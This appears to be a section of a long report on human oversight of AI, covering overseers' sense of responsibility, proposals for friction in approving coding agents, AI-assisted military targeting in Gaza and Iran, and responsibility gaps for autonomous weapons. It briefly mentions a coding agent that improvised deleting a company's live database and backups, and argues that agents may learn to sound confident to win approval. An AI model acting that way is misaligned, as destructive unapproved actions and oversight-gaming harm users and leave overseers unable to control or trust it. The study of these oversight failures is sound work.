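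### Whether overseers feel responsible

A person who approves an action usually becomes responsible for it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether overseers feel this responsibility when software has already made most of the choice.

In one experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. In each one, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the options it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. The correct action was always available in the first nine emergencies. In the last, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one. They then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

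Participants with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. Participants with a single option also made the best and fastest decisions, while those with two options did no better than those with six. In this experiment, software improved the results only when it removed the choice entirely, which was also when people felt least responsible. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer in such cases.

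The paper reports no change in how participants judged the developer. Its summary also reports no change in how they judged the AI system, but the detailed results contradict this, showing a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

No participant could have prevented the last crash, yet those with several options felt more responsible for it. They may also have been thinking of earlier crashes that they had caused, because people who could choose made more mistakes. If the effect is real, though, an interface that offers a few options could lead overseers to accept blame for failures they could not have prevented, which would add a psychological cause to the moral crumple zone.

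The drone experiment is only partly comparable to approval prompts, because rejecting a coding agent's command usually prevents it, whereas rejecting every action did not save the drone. Participants rejected every action in under 2 per cent of decisions. A developer who clicks "approve" therefore has a real choice and is more plausibly responsible than the participant with one button. But this depends on the developer understanding the command, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that most users were not reading closely enough to do so.

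### Asking reviewers to give reasons first

Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, of the AI company Hugging Face, and Samir Passi, who also studied agents with Singh, think the way companies build agents makes this worse. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy reports that Ghosh described the person as a biological tool for giving consent.

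They argue that users who want the agent to finish their task must also look for reasons to stop it. Because the agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than users can read them, users fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent explanations or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Users also lose skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge's operators did.

The newer part of the argument is a feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users approve of their work. If tired users approve anything that sounds confident, training may reward agents for sounding confident and presenting plans that are easy to skim. The agents would then become harder to oversee without anybody intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have no measurements showing that it has happened.

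They propose making approval harder at the moments that matter, which they call strategic friction. Reviewers would record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation could not sway it. At high-stakes moments the program would show the reviewer questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?", and it would not take a consequential step until the reviewer had explicitly verified it. The written answers would also let an auditor check later whether the reviewer had understood the decision. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to add breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI and planted errors.

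They do not estimate how much time this would take, although Kopalnia Wiedzy notes that delays, breaks and training are expensive when everyone is in a hurry. As a rough estimate, a developer who gets 100 prompts a day and spends 30 seconds explaining each approval would lose 50 minutes a day, and many developers would switch the prompts off. Explaining only the five riskiest approvals would take two and a half minutes. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending five minutes writing reasons for each pull request would take under four hours a month for each developer's output. That is manageable, but a pull request comes too late to stop a command that has already run.

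Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that agents take actions users must authorise, rather than returning results for them to judge, and are improving faster than people can adjust. They agree that better tools would help, but argue that better explanations won't solve the problem because explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a system too much. They also argue that nobody has yet shown that models can be aligned reliably enough to make oversight unnecessary.

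A harder problem for the proposal is that giving reasons can become a formality, since a developer can paste the same sentence into every box or ask an AI model to write it. Mitchell and colleagues admit that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI, and they tested none of these measures on coding agents. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of plans, which offers some support for asking fewer, larger questions. However, approving a plan would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent improvised the deletion after meeting an unexpected obstacle. Mitchell and colleagues also warn against treating a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

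Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues make much the same observation, that people approve too easily, but draw opposite conclusions. Anthropic takes most approvals away from the user, while Mitchell and colleagues want the user to put more effort into approving. The two approaches can be combined by having software handle routine commands and requiring people to justify the few that cannot be undone. Either way, a program must first recognise which commands those are. Railway's system accepted a request to delete PocketOS's live database and its backups without asking anyone to confirm it.

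## AI-assisted target selection in Gaza and Iran

Armed forces also use software that proposes actions, such as bombing a particular building or person, for someone to approve. An officer who approves a proposal without looking closely can kill people nobody meant to attack. Israeli and American officials respond to this concern by saying that a person makes the decision. In May 2026, US Vice President J.D. Vance told Air Force Academy graduates that military personnel must keep the final say over targets chosen with AI, as Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says* reports.

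### What +972 reported about Lavender

Yuval Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, described a system the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), the officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics each person shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names.

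The army did not require officers to find out why Lavender had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man, according to the passage quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* describes another system, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a marked man had returned home, often to his family.

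The officers knew that about 10 per cent of the people Lavender marked were not militants. They told +972 that intelligence staff had checked several hundred names by hand, and that the army approved wide use of the list after this sample showed 90 per cent accuracy. If the rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Checking a target's sex would catch very few of these errors. Fortune reports that the data used to build Lavender included some civil defence workers, and a male civil defence worker would pass this check.

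At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. At half an hour each, they would take 18,500 hours, which 100 officers working eight hours a day could finish in just over three weeks. That delay would matter for checking a man's location, which can change within the hour, but much less for checking whether he belongs to Hamas. The officers told +972 that they spent only seconds because the list was long and most people on it were of little importance. As with Cigna's refusals, the organisation could have checked more closely but didn't think it was worth the time.

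The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the Guardian, which published the story alongside +972, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it also said the data was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because officers can treat a list as advisory in principle and still approve nearly every name on it.

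Fortune could not confirm the officers' account, and no outside investigator has published an examination of the list or the accuracy sample. It is also not known how many people on the list Israel killed, or how many of those were militants. Even if the officers were right about everything, Lavender ranked names and was not adaptable in the way an AI agent is. The harm they described came from how long the list was and how brief the checks were.

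### Maven and the pace of the Iran campaign

The American military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. On 28 February 2026 the United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said they relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. An article reposted on SoylentNews, which draws on Palantir's public demonstrations, describes how it works:

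1. Maven collects data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted communications.
2. Image-recognition software finds objects in this data and classifies them. Yellow boxes on the operator's screen mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.
3. Another program recommends which aircraft or other platform should attack each target, and with which munition.
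4. People decide whether to strike. The annual defence law for 2026 calls decisions about targeting and launching weapons "inherently governmental".

Language models were added later. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that Maven was running Anthropic's Claude during the war and helped to generate and prioritise targets. Image recognition can find a missile launcher in a photograph, but a language model can also read reports and compare them with other evidence. Summers does not separate Claude's contribution from that of Maven's older software, so it is unclear how many targets depended on a language model.

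Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the company had refused to support weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. This limit still allowed Claude to propose targets for a person to approve. On 27 February, the day before the bombing began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products.

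SoylentNews's article reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the agency that analyses satellite imagery, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. One Army corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. If one person judged each recommendation, a team of 20 handling 1,000 an hour would have 72 seconds for each, while a team of 2,000 would have two hours.

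The actual campaign seems to have moved more slowly than that. Maven reportedly helped the military process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. At that rate, 20 people on duty around the clock would have had nearly half an hour for each target. That is enough time for an officer to look at a recent satellite image of a building, if the officer has one and thinks to check it. Planners can also prepare many targets before a war starts.

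### What investigators found about the Minab school

On the first day of the campaign, at least one American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times. Klare puts the death toll at more than 170. Just Security, a legal analysis site, notes that the school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which are a lawful target.

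The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had created the strike's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of the base they were attacking. The Washington Post (2026) reported a similar account from a US official and a person familiar with the targeting.

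These findings come from people who described an unpublished inquiry. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings. An official told CNN, in a report carried by the television station KEYT, that independent investigators had given Central Command their findings in April and that the failures behind the strike went back years. In October, sources told Bloomberg that senior Pentagon officials wanted to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way.

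The evidence about AI's part is weaker. Bloomberg reported that investigators found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI to be contributing causes. This is the best evidence that AI played a part, but the Pentagon has not published the finding, and Bloomberg's summary does not name a system or explain what it did. Staff may have trusted a recommendation from Maven or a summary that repeated old data. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to the Pentagon in September about possible "faulty AI-assisted military operations", but their letter is only an allegation.

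*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, and the sources said that ignoring them contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, the software flagged the problem and people ignored it, much as Knight Capital's staff left 97 warning emails unread. Staff could still have relied too heavily on AI at another stage. But the school was a fixed building, so officers could have checked it at any time before the war.

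### How much checking the law requires

The law of armed conflict sets three main tests for an attack: distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions covers precautions most fully. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the basic rules bind them as customary law.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objects, so an officer must know a building's current use or a person's role. Staff can collect information about a building months ahead, but they must keep it up to date. Establishing that someone is a militant can take long intelligence work, and spending 20 seconds confirming that he is a man adds almost nothing. The protocol also says that attackers should treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It sets no permitted error rate, so a target list's 90 per cent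 accuracy does not by itself determine whether attacks based on it comply with the rule. Much depends on whether a closer look would have separated the civilians from the militants.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The commander therefore needs to know who is likely to be in or near the target when the weapon lands, and nobody can know that weeks in advance. Software can estimate the number of people in a building, but deciding how many deaths a target justifies is a moral judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that militaries are starting to use AI in this judgement too.

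The officers who spoke to +972 said that, early in the war, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender marked. The military said its procedures require an individual assessment for every target. If the officers were right, an approver could apply this fixed limit in seconds without considering whether killing that particular man justified a family's deaths.

Rapid approval most affects the duty to take feasible precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew under missile fire can check less than a planner choosing a building for the first day of a war. The law therefore allows less checking when the enemy acts fast, but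 a commander who hurries unnecessarily has a much weaker excuse.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. CNN's account would strengthen this argument, because if the targeting platform had prompted staff to check the data again, a check was evidently possible. Faster software can also raise the standard for feasible precautions, because a commander can less easily claim there was no time to look at a recent image of a building if Maven can find one in seconds. A mistaken strike is not automatically unlawful, though, since the law judges commanders by the information they had or should reasonably have obtained.

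Summers explains that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser says whether the military could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser says whether it should. A lawful strike may still divide an alliance or lead local people to stop cooperating. No rule determines whether the military should strike, so that is hard to decide in seconds.

The Washington hearing of 16 September 2026 took up the same problem. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), shows that the bipartisan congressional commission wanted to examine whether existing law can deal with military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, and critics warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can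 authenticate, critics warn*). None of the five listed witnesses represented the Pentagon or Palantir; they came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university.

The Minab reports support part of this warning, because officers approved a target without confirming what it was. The reports do not show that the software's pace made confirmation impossible.

### Whether a final approval is enough

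An officer with plenty of time may still add little if a machine has already decided what the officer sees. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues this about agents built on language models in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026). The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Her main concern is data fusion, the step that combines many sources into one picture of the battlefield.

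Davidovic acknowledges it is unclear how far militaries have got with such agents. But she quotes the AI strategy of January 2026, in which the Pentagon promises to develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Whitworth has also said that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June, according to SoylentNews.

In her example, a commander believes that a hostage is on one of several trucks and asks an agent to find out which. Older software could look only for things its programmers had specified. The agent can work out what would count as evidence, redirect a sensor, and find that three cameras have recorded a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes. It then identifies the most likely truck for the commander.

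The agent has made several decisions that would once have required a person. It has chosen to collect more evidence and decided whether it needed human help. It has also interpreted the order and the data, and chosen which of several conflicting reports to trust. Programmers can write a rule about when to call a person, but the language model may still have to decide whether the rule applies. Davidovic adds that an agent can replace its smaller goals as circumstances change. Because it remembers earlier missions, it may also treat two situations differently when they look the same to an officer.

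She argues that human judgement must, at a minimum, be part of the explanation of why an outcome happened. If an officer approves a strike on one building and not another, the reason usually lies in the data about the two buildings. When an agent has selected and interpreted that data, the officer's approval explains very little of the outcome.

Some critics reply that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the system. International discussions of autonomous weapons already count some judgement before deployment as a form of human control. Davidovic accepts that a person need not decide at every step, but she argues that judgement can be too far from the outcome to serve the purposes people want it for, such as safety and tracing responsibility. An agent turns the commander's intention into goals of its own and revises them using its memory, so she doubts that either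 the developers' intentions or the commander's could adequately explain a particular strike.

She takes seriously the objection that live monitoring would also be a form of judgement. But she thinks the volume of processing would force people to monitor the agent through another AI system, which would also have to interpret events. The human monitor would then be judging whether the agent was working as expected, not whether the evidence justified an attack.

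The remaining objection, which officials rely on, is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges the innocent man. She signed the papers, but the officer's omission mainly explains the mistake.

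The comparison is persuasive about the approver, but it applies without AI too. Commanders have always worked from evidence that someone else selected, and the old data at Minab reportedly came from a human agency. When investigators look further back than the approver, they may find the analyst who left something out and ask why, but if an AI agent made the mistake, there may be no such person.

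However, Davidovic's reply to the critics who point to design is too broad. Designers could program the targeting system to reject any building without an image from the past month, and keep that rule outside the language model. If the rule stopped a strike on a school, the designers' judgement would explain the outcome. Her own recommendations include such controls, which the model does not interpret. Design can therefore supply meaningful judgement when people have anticipated the danger and the agent cannot change the rule, but much less when the mistake comes from the agent's own reading of ambiguous evidence.

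Summers treats automated air defences as an intermediate case because they can complete an engagement without a person, but only within narrow limits that people set beforehand. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, raises concerns about proposals to extend autonomous targeting to ground operations and cities, because the behaviour of trained systems is hard to predict in conditions unlike their training.

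*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that targeting software can contain political choices that commanders do not notice. The cut-off on Lavender's 100-point scale would be one example. Lowering it would add people to the list, but an officer looking at a single name would not see that anyone had lowered it.

Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use these agents for data fusion in lethal operations under current or foreseeable conditions. But she calls a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, stronger technical controls and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome. She also wants governments to stop treating human sign-off as the main safeguard where it has no real effect, since relying on it may distract them from measures that would work. Summers is more optimistic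 about human control. He wants allied governments to decide now which judgements must stay human and to use AI to improve oversight as well as speed.

### The military case for speed

Some threats leave no time for deliberation. In May the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, told senators that the department's policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that one of his examples was a space-based interceptor, which might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys.

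That is a strong argument for automation in missile defence, where the target is clearly a weapon, and a reasonable one for quick decisions about a mobile launcher, which may fire or drive away within minutes. It does little to justify hurried approval of a fixed building on a list that planners have had time to review.

Officials also value speed more generally. In a January speech, Hegseth praised a rule he credited to Elon Musk: question every requirement, delete the dumb ones and "accelerate like hell". The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, which quotes him, also reports the claim that Maven speeds up targeting decisions tenfold with no loss of analytical judgement. The time saved is much easier to measure than the quality of the judgement.

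Supporters add that AI can reduce civilian deaths, as the United States argued in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. According to the Lowy Institute article, they usually reason that designers can train machines to avoid harming civilians, and that machines do not get tired or act out of rage or revenge. Maven's display of no-strike zones could help, and software that shortens the search for targets could give staff more time to check each one.

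Whether staff get that time depends on what commanders ask for. According to the officers who spoke to +972, the Israeli army used Lavender to produce a much longer list of targets, and the checks stayed short. American officials advertise Maven mainly by how many targets it can process and how many people it replaces. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that Hegseth has also expressed contempt for "stupid rules of engagement" meant to limit civilian harm.

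To test the claim about civilian deaths, researchers would need to compare similar strikes planned with and without AI, and neither military has published the records needed. According to SoylentNews's article, the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, found in March that Hegseth had closed the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and halved the staff of its weapons-testing office. Congress is trying to obtain at least the Minab report. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand it over within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon says the investigation is unfinished.

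## Who is responsible when a weapon selects its own target

According to the armies involved, a person approved each strike in Gaza and Iran. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without such approval. Philosophers have argued for two decades about who is to blame when such a weapon kills the wrong people, and some think nobody may be. The debate is mostly about imagined machines, but air defence provides real cases, because missiles arrive so fast that armies automated their defences early.

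### Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

The American Patriot system detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires its own missiles at them. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the soldiers believed it was attacking them. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because the jet's identification equipment had failed.

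The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the soldiers had about a minute to decide and followed their rules for self-defence. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course. The inquiry criticised the classification criteria for being too broad and the training for not preparing the soldiers to recognise false alarms.

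On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that a person can be blamed for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can choose freely between alternatives in light of those facts. With ordinary machines, he says, who meets these conditions depends on the operating manual. It describes what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who relies on it has control and accepts responsibility. For example, the owner is responsible if a candle burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer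 is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines an office building whose lifts adapt to the flow of passengers and one day strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lifts learn by trial and error while carrying people, so they will inevitably make some errors, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this one. Engineers also can't read what a neural network has learned as a list of rules. They can only test it, and a network that keeps learning may behave differently after the test.

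Matthias thinks modern societies will not give up such machines, so they must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without adequate warning of the danger. In another, he dismisses statistical assurances, such as a finding that 97 per cent of lifts perform close to their best, because they do not rule out an error. That is reasonable when deciding who caused one particular delay, but the statistic is important evidence when deciding who knowingly accepted a certain rate of errors. Several of his critics' replies depend on this difference.

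### Sparrow on the programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that a war can be just only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, killing enemies without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for a reason, for example that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction. He then considers whom to put on trial.

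If the programmers warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the military accepted that risk. More importantly, Sparrow argues that a weapon that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because the officer's orders influence its choice without determining it. Beyond some point, he argues, it becomes unfair to blame the officer.

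The remaining candidate is the machine, but Sparrow argues that people can hold something morally responsible only if they could punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that could move others to sympathy or remorse. He doubts that machines will ever have this capacity. If they did, they would be moral persons, and sending them to war in place of soldiers would still put persons at risk.

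Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but are too young to be blamed for them. The comparison also suggests a reply to Sparrow, since most people would blame a commander who sent armed children into a village, and would blame him more because he could not control them. Sparrow might answer that they blame the commander for using children, rather than for each killing. But a court could still convict the commander of recklessly causing the villagers' deaths, and could treat an officer who released an uncontrollable weapon the same way.

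### What speed takes away and what adaptability takes away

Speed mainly weakens control while the machine is running. Matthias writes that people cannot supervise a machine in real time if it processes too many variables too quickly, or if it has better information than they do, as in radar-based flight control. Patriot's operators had both problems, since they had a minute to decide and depended on the system's radar. But speed does not stop people from learning beforehand how a machine behaves. Patriot applied fixed criteria, which engineers could have tested against the flight path of a returning jet.

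Adaptability mainly weakens this advance knowledge, because the machine may act in ways that no test revealed. If the machine is also fast, the conditions of knowledge and control both fail. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes dividing the concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", which roughly match these two conditions.

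By these standards, the Patriot shootdowns did not create a full responsibility gap. Sparrow says that the autonomous weapons of his day resembled other long-range weapons that can go astray. But he adds that a version of his problem arises when people make the final decision but rely on a computer to identify the target. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado were in that position.

A fair test of the replies to Matthias and Sparrow therefore also needs a harder case. Suppose a battery could revise its own criteria, and after a week of attacks it learned to treat a wider range of fast, descending objects as missiles and shot down the Tornado as a result.

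### Whether the commander has control after all

Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, even though they don't control how it chooses its targets. On his account, a commander has this control if the harm would occur if they gave the order and would not occur otherwise, and if the same is true in relevantly similar situations. Someone who fires blindly into a crowd is responsible for a resulting death even though they did not choose who died.

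This answer works well for Sparrow's bomber if the commander knew that the bomber tended to kill prisoners. It works less well for the officer in charge of a single Patriot battery. In nearly all similar situations, switching on the battery would not have led to the loss of a friendly aircraft, so the Tornado's destruction did not reliably follow from the order.

The answer works better higher up the chain of command. Suppose each friendly flight had a 1 in 20,000 chance of being hit by a Patriot. Over 40,000 flights, the chance of losing at least one aircraft would be 86 per cent. A general who approved the criteria for every battery could expect such a loss and change the criteria to make it less likely, but a lieutenant at one battery could do neither.

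Himmelreich also limits his claim to commanders who have a real choice, where using the weapon risks harm and holding it back does not. Air defence commanders seldom have that choice. Iraq was firing ballistic missiles at the forces in Kuwait, so switching the batteries off would have put other people in danger.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can be used to decide who is responsible. This fits the real Patriot case, since the British inquiry mainly criticized criteria and training, which the soldiers at the battery did not decide. It also helps with the battery that learns. Whoever allowed it to rewrite its criteria in combat without retesting them could not have foreseen the loss of this particular Tornado, but could have foreseen that untested criteria might endanger friendly aircraft. This argument fails only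 if the officers took every reasonable precaution and had no reason to expect such a mistake.

A general who chooses an unpredictable weapon accepts the risk in a sense that a junior officer who must use it does not. Holding the junior officer responsible would create another moral crumple zone.

### Whether a gap would matter

Others accept that nobody may be to blame for some deaths but deny that this makes the weapons wrong. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) summarises Simpson and Müller's version of this argument. Simpson and Müller argue that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse although nobody was careless, and that it can accept similar failures from AI if the technology reduces the total risk, the risk to each person is as small as possible, and engineers make failures as rare as is technically feasible. Some philosophers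 see no need to close gaps in responsibility. They can point out that victims can receive compensation even if nobody is to blame, and that a weapon that kills fewer people by mistake may do more good than having somebody to blame.

The Patriots of 2003 did not meet Simpson and Müller's conditions. They protected troops on the ground but exposed aircrew to a new danger from their own side, which narrower criteria and better training could have reduced. People had therefore made mistakes they could be criticised for. The learning battery is difficult for a different reason, because an engineer can't certify its failure rate if the criteria change after the test. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object more generally that lawyers are still arguing about what counts as reasonable care with AI. A theory that relies on reasonable care assumes they have settled this.

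Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technology. Much of what happened after the Tornado was lost supports him. Investigators asked for explanations, criticised decisions and recommended changes without having to find a criminal. But this may not be enough for the worst cases. If Sparrow's aircraft bombed surrendering soldiers, their families would probably want a trial, and a flexible view of responsibility does not by itself identify anyone to prosecute.

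### Four gaps in place of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate has treated four problems as one, though each has its own causes. Some of these problems are older than AI, because it has always been hard to find one person at fault in a large organisation. The Tornado case shows how the four differ.

| Gap | What is missing | In the Tornado case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | The soldiers followed their rules, and several groups shared responsibility for the criteria and training |
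| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The soldiers could say why they fired, but perhaps not why the software had identified a missile |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain their decisions to a public body | Britain published an inquiry |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | The soldiers' training had not prepared them for false alarms |

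Active responsibility can fail, for example, when soldiers know the law but use a new AI weapon illegally because they lack technical training or can't resist pressure from their superiors.

The division is useful because a remedy for one problem may not fix another. A trial can punish a careless officer without teaching anyone to question a radar display. A better display can help soldiers explain a decision, but the public still won't know what happened if the army keeps its records secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise "solutionism", the belief that a new technical tool or law will be enough. They want engineers and institutions to design systems for meaningful human control, so that the systems respond to the relevant human reasons.

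For the real Tornado case, this reply is the most helpful because it draws attention to training and criteria that people could have improved before anyone died. It does less to answer Sparrow, because even if the army trained its soldiers well, explained the learning battery's decisions and published every record, there might still be nobody who deserved punishment. Baum and colleagues would still require the person who set the system's limits to answer for the harm, regardless of fault, but that would not make the person guilty.

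### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense regulates how its forces develop and use autonomous weapons without settling the philosophical question of who is responsible for their actions. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, permits weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that their design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

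This does not mean that a person must approve each target. American officials have said at the UN that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right level of judgement varies between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding when, where and under what rules to use a system. If ballistic missiles are approaching, a commander's decision to switch a Patriot battery to automatic fire may be enough judgement, even if nobody examines each object on the radar.

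The directive also contains firmer duties. The military must test these weapons realistically, including against opponents who adapt. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the directive exempts from these reviews some supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and Patriot does this kind of work. The lack of time to deliberate during an attack is a weak reason to skip a review that takes place years earlier, and the shootdowns show that defensive weapons also need one.

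The directive resembles Himmelreich's account in placing responsibility on the people who decide to use a weapon. The directive's weakness is that it requires "appropriate" judgement without setting a minimum. After an accident, an investigator can establish that the military skipped a test, but will find it much harder to prove that a commander used too little judgement.

In May 2026 the Pentagon's research chief called for changes to this policy. The annual defence law calls targeting and launch decisions "inherently governmental", which usually means that the government may not hand the work to contractors. If it means only that here, the term does not prevent a military commander from leaving a battery on automatic.

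### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, its members gave a group of governmental experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, according to the Turkish news site Anews. The experts had already agreed on possible elements of the instrument. In 2028 they are to recommend whether it should be legally binding.

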